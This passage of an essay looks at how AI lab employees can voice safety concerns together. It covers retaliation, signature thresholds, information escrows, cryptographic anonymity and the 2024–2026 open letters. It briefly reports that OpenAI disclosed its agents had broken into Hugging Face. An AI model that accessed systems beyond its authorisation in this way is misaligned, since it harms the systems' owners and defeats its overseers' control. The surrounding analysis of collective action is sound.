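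An outsider can't tell from the published statements whether this was retaliation. Employers often keep quiet about why they dismissed someone, to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, so OpenAI's silence doesn't prove a cover-up. The company also has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets. If staff pass on more than they should, a lab may stop letting auditors in. The three also had good reason to present themselves as victims of retaliation, and they may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

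OpenAI staff have to decide what to do without knowing who is right. A careful employee has little to fear if the three broke a clear rule, but if they didn't, even someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator may be at risk. As long as OpenAI gives no details, the cautious choice is to say less to METR, and perhaps to anyone. Staff may have drawn the same lesson from an earlier case. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

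SB 53 might not have protected anyone who took a concern to METR. According to LawAI, a covered employee can safely report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, even though they may be best able to understand a technical warning. The law doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either.

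If the dismissals did frighten people, reports could fall even as concerns rose. For example, staff at a lab might have 40 serious concerns one year and report a quarter of them, making ten reports, then have 50 the next year and report only a tenth, making five. A board that watched only the number of reports would think safety had improved. To avoid this mistake, it could have an outside body survey staff anonymously every year, asking whether they had held back a serious concern and whether they would trust the channel with the next one.

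## Can researchers state a concern together without being exposed alone?

A joint public statement gives staff some protection, because an employer can fire three signatories more easily than three hundred. But somebody has to sign first, and if nobody else joins, that researcher has taken the risk alone.

### How one person can stop a letter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem in 1978 using an imaginary riot, and his example applies equally to a letter. Suppose 100 researchers share a worry, and each will sign a letter about it once enough others have. One needs no earlier signatures, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to a researcher who needs 99. The first signs, which is enough for the second to sign, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

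Now suppose the researcher who needed one earlier signature needs two instead. The boldest researcher signs, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two names. The letter gets one signature instead of 100, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

The number of signatures on a statement doesn't reliably show how many researchers agree with it. If 100 researchers share a concern but only one signs, an outsider would probably take the signer for a crank, and the other 99 might each conclude that few colleagues share their worry, which is pluralistic ignorance. A long list can mislead too, since people may sign because everyone around them has.

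### Escrows and conditional pledges

An *information escrow* removes the need for a first signatory. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a trusted agent hold people's statements privately and pass them on only when enough others have made matching ones. One of its main examples is sexual harassment, where victims may stay silent for fear of being the only accuser. Staff at an AI lab could deposit a statement that they put the risk of extinction above 10%, and the agent could publish all the names once 50 people had done so.

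In a *conditional pledge*, each person sets their own condition, such as "I will sign if at least 20 others do". The organiser then finds the largest number *n* for which at least *n* people are willing to sign alongside *n* − 1 others. In the example where the letter stalled at one signature, *n* is 100, because even the most reluctant researcher needs only 99 others. The pledge lets all 100 sign at once without anyone relaxing their condition.

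A conditional pledge can fail if people ask for more co-signers than they need. If 100 researchers would each sign with 30 others but all write "150" to be safe, the organiser can't publish anything. Some researchers also care more about who signs than how many do, and would rather see their manager's name than those of 50 strangers. An escrow may even suppress a warning if a researcher who would have spoken up alone deposits her statement and waits for matching statements that never come.

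A hostile employer could also abuse an escrow. If the agent publishes once it has 50 statements, a lab that planted 49 false ones would expose the first real one. Checking that everyone has a company email address wouldn't prevent this, because the lab can create as many addresses as it likes.

### Proving employment without giving a name

Some people will sign a letter only if their names stay off it. Readers then need some assurance that "Anonymous, OpenAI" works at OpenAI. Organisers usually check each signer's employment and publish only the employer, so these "anonymous" signatures are in fact confidential, since the organisers know who signed.

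Verifying that signatories work where they say they do can itself expose them. If an organiser sends a confirmation link to a work email address, the message passes through the employer's mail server, where the company could find it. A photograph of a staff badge avoids the server but gives the organiser a name and a face. Organisers can also accidentally leak what they collect. In 2018 TechCrunch reported that Blind, an app where verified employees discuss their companies anonymously, had left exposed a database containing some users' work email addresses.

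Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. StealthNote, a small website, lets employees of a company post without giving their names. Their browser produces a mathematical proof that they can log in to one of the company's Google accounts, without revealing which one. The employer may still see in its records that someone used a work account to log in to an unfamiliar site.

Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs a cryptographic escrow where students who have been sexually assaulted can record who did it. The design keeps entries unreadable, even to Callisto, unless two students name the same person. It uses a technique called *secret sharing*. Suppose the key that unlocks the entries is 17. The system takes the line *y* = 17 + 4*x* and gives each student one point on it, such as (1, 21) or (2, 25). One point is consistent with any key, because a line through it can cross the *y*-axis at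 any height, but two points determine the line and reveal the 17. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing. A curve that takes 50 points to determine could keep a letter's signatories secret until 50 people had joined. No letter by AI lab staff appears to have used either method so far.

### The letters of June 2024 and February 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees called for a "right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

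The letter's thirteen signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". Platformer complained that they gave few details about what had gone wrong. Confidentiality agreements might explain this, but readers still had little to check. Thirteen people can't represent the staff of any lab, but the letter is better evidence of the harm current employees expected if they were seen criticising OpenAI.

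In the February 2026 letter "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. They thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

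Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 signatures on the open letter on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories were unnamed, and the organisers said they had verified that all were current employees. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that Google and OpenAI staff had later backed Anthropic in a court filing. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total at almost a thousand.

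This growth is consistent with Granovetter's chain reaction, but also with people signing as soon as they heard about the letter, however many others had signed. An organiser could test whether earlier signatures matter by showing the running total to a random half of the staff invited to sign. Signing the letter also doesn't show what someone thinks about extinction, because a person can oppose autonomous weapons and still consider talk of AI takeover silly.

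### *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest of the three letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In it, lab employees warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

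The open letter described in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* launched with 1,134 signatures and had 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Because more than 1,000 names appeared on the first day, the organisers had probably collected most of them in private. That would have worked as an informal escrow, since nobody had to be the first to sign in public.

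Signatories used a company email address or other evidence to prove where they worked, and the organisers suggested a photo of a staff badge (Huxiu, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车*, 2026). On the first day, akrolsmir saved a copy of the list, which contains 867 named and 267 unnamed people (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening, using employee numbers from LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints his figures:

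| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Huxiu instead estimated that nearly one in four people at Anthropic had signed, but that would be true only if the company had about 2,100 employees. Trask's figures are more believable, though LinkedIn profiles are often out of date. His totals also cover all staff, and the signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as scientists, so the share of researchers who signed could be quite different. The Google figure is especially doubtful because some signatories work outside the company's AI lab.

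The 90% or more who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree. Some may never have seen the letter, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. More people signed later, and by October 394 OpenAI employees had done so, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed researchers.

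### When the chief executive signs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies then endorsed it. Anthropic said "We support this petition", and OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

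An employee takes little risk with her employer by signing a text that the employer helped write. At Anthropic, not signing may even have felt riskier. To see how much this matters, suppose half of a lab's staff hold some view, and a letter or pledge expresses it.

| | Believers who sign | Others who sign | Chance that a signatory believes it | Chance that a non-signatory believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
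| Letter, boss's opinion unknown | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Letter, boss has signed | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Pledge to stop work | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% |

When the boss signs, the share of staff who sign doubles from 22.5% to 45%, and each name becomes weaker evidence of what the signer believes. With a pledge that requires a large sacrifice, each name is very strong evidence, but an outsider learns almost nothing from a missing name.

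The executives' influence on the July signatories depends on when the signatories learned of their support. Someone who signed weeks before launch, without knowing whether Amodei would sign, took more of a risk than someone who joined on 30 July. The published list doesn't give the order in which people signed.

Staff at Meta had less protection. On the day the letter came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist and about 60 of his colleagues had signed it anyway. Each of their signatures is probably better evidence of sincere concern than one from an Anthropic employee, though Zuckerberg had not threatened anyone.

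Withheld names are another rough sign of fear. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned their chief executive in a letter that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage", and none of them was named (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*). About half of the signatories withheld their names from the February letter, which urged bosses to hold firm. For the July letter, 24% (267 people) did so, even though some of the bosses had signed it. The organisers may have had different rules about names, so the comparison is loose. The July signatories who withheld their names may have been worried about future employers, the government or abuse online.

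Critics repeated the charge that leading labs raise alarms to keep competitors out, and some doubted the companies' good faith. The Next Web quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories had already answered that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. That answer may be sincere, but a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would say the same thing.

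### What soft wording hides

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called the July letter progress but "a far cry from real candor". The signatories opened by writing that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a field whose experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", which a politician could read as today's security breaches and a signatory as machines replacing humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control.

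Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft and that Soares's version was better on the merits. But he thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". He believed the organisers could not have said more without losing people or companies whose support mattered.

Mowshowitz's answer is convincing as political advice, but it also explains why the letter reveals so little about what each signatory believes. Some signatories published comments that show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must slow down to survive. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. *More than 1,200 AI workers across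 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon signed in July, when Coxon still worked at Anthropic. Six weeks later, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Readers could not have inferred that estimate from his signature, which looked the same as Sawyer's.

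Executives sometimes sign blunter statements. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But signing committed them to very little, because the statement included no particular policy.

Organisers could gather a long list of signatories and still show how far their concern goes. They could offer several statements of increasing strength, ask each person to mark the strongest one they accept, and publish only the totals. Suppose 1,000 people accept that the world may need tools to pace AI, 400 of them also want the option to stop, and 100 of those want to stop now. A letter with only the mildest wording would get 1,000 signatures but wouldn't show how many people wanted more. People would have to trust the organisers with their private choices, but the unnamed signatories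 already trust them with their identities.

### A pledge to stop work

In May 2026 a contributor to an online forum proposed a much more demanding pledge. Researchers at frontier labs would stop working on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers across the labs made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but refuse to work on anything except safety. A website would show how many people had pledged at each lab, with the labs disguised as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on.

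The author thought the totals would be useful even if the stoppage never happened, because they would show how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the race. That could inform outsiders, who might reasonably wonder how worried researchers are if they keep building the technology. However, a researcher can be very worried and still refuse to pledge. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said in September that companies keep going partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors. An employee who shares that fear may think that walking out would make things worse. A commenter on the proposal estimated that labs he considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind, so a year-long halt would need their staff too.

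Some researchers also have far more to lose than others. A foreigner on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and staff at Chinese labs could face trouble from their government. A low total at a lab might therefore reflect how many foreigners work there.

A conditional pledge is also weak evidence of belief if nobody expects the condition to be met. Suppose walking out would cost a researcher $200,000. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that enough people will join, the expected cost of her pledge is $2,000. At 50%, it is $100,000. Early pledges would therefore be the weakest evidence, and later ones would be stronger as the total approached the target. A researcher could also pledge and then not walk out, since no one could force her to.

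The author admitted that there may be no risk-free way to check a work email address, and wanted to survey researchers first to see whether any version would attract them. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone willing, but no one appears to have taken it on. Two months later, more than 1,000 lab employees signed a letter that didn't require them to stop anything.

A secret ballot would let staff act together without publishing any names. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), about 1,200 employees at Google DeepMind's London office will soon vote on whether to form a union. The union's supporters want the right to refuse some work on ethical grounds, particularly work for armed forces. A vote for the union won't reveal anyone's estimate of extinction risk, and some people may vote for it only to get better pay. Unlike an open letter, though,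 a ballot also counts the people who vote no.
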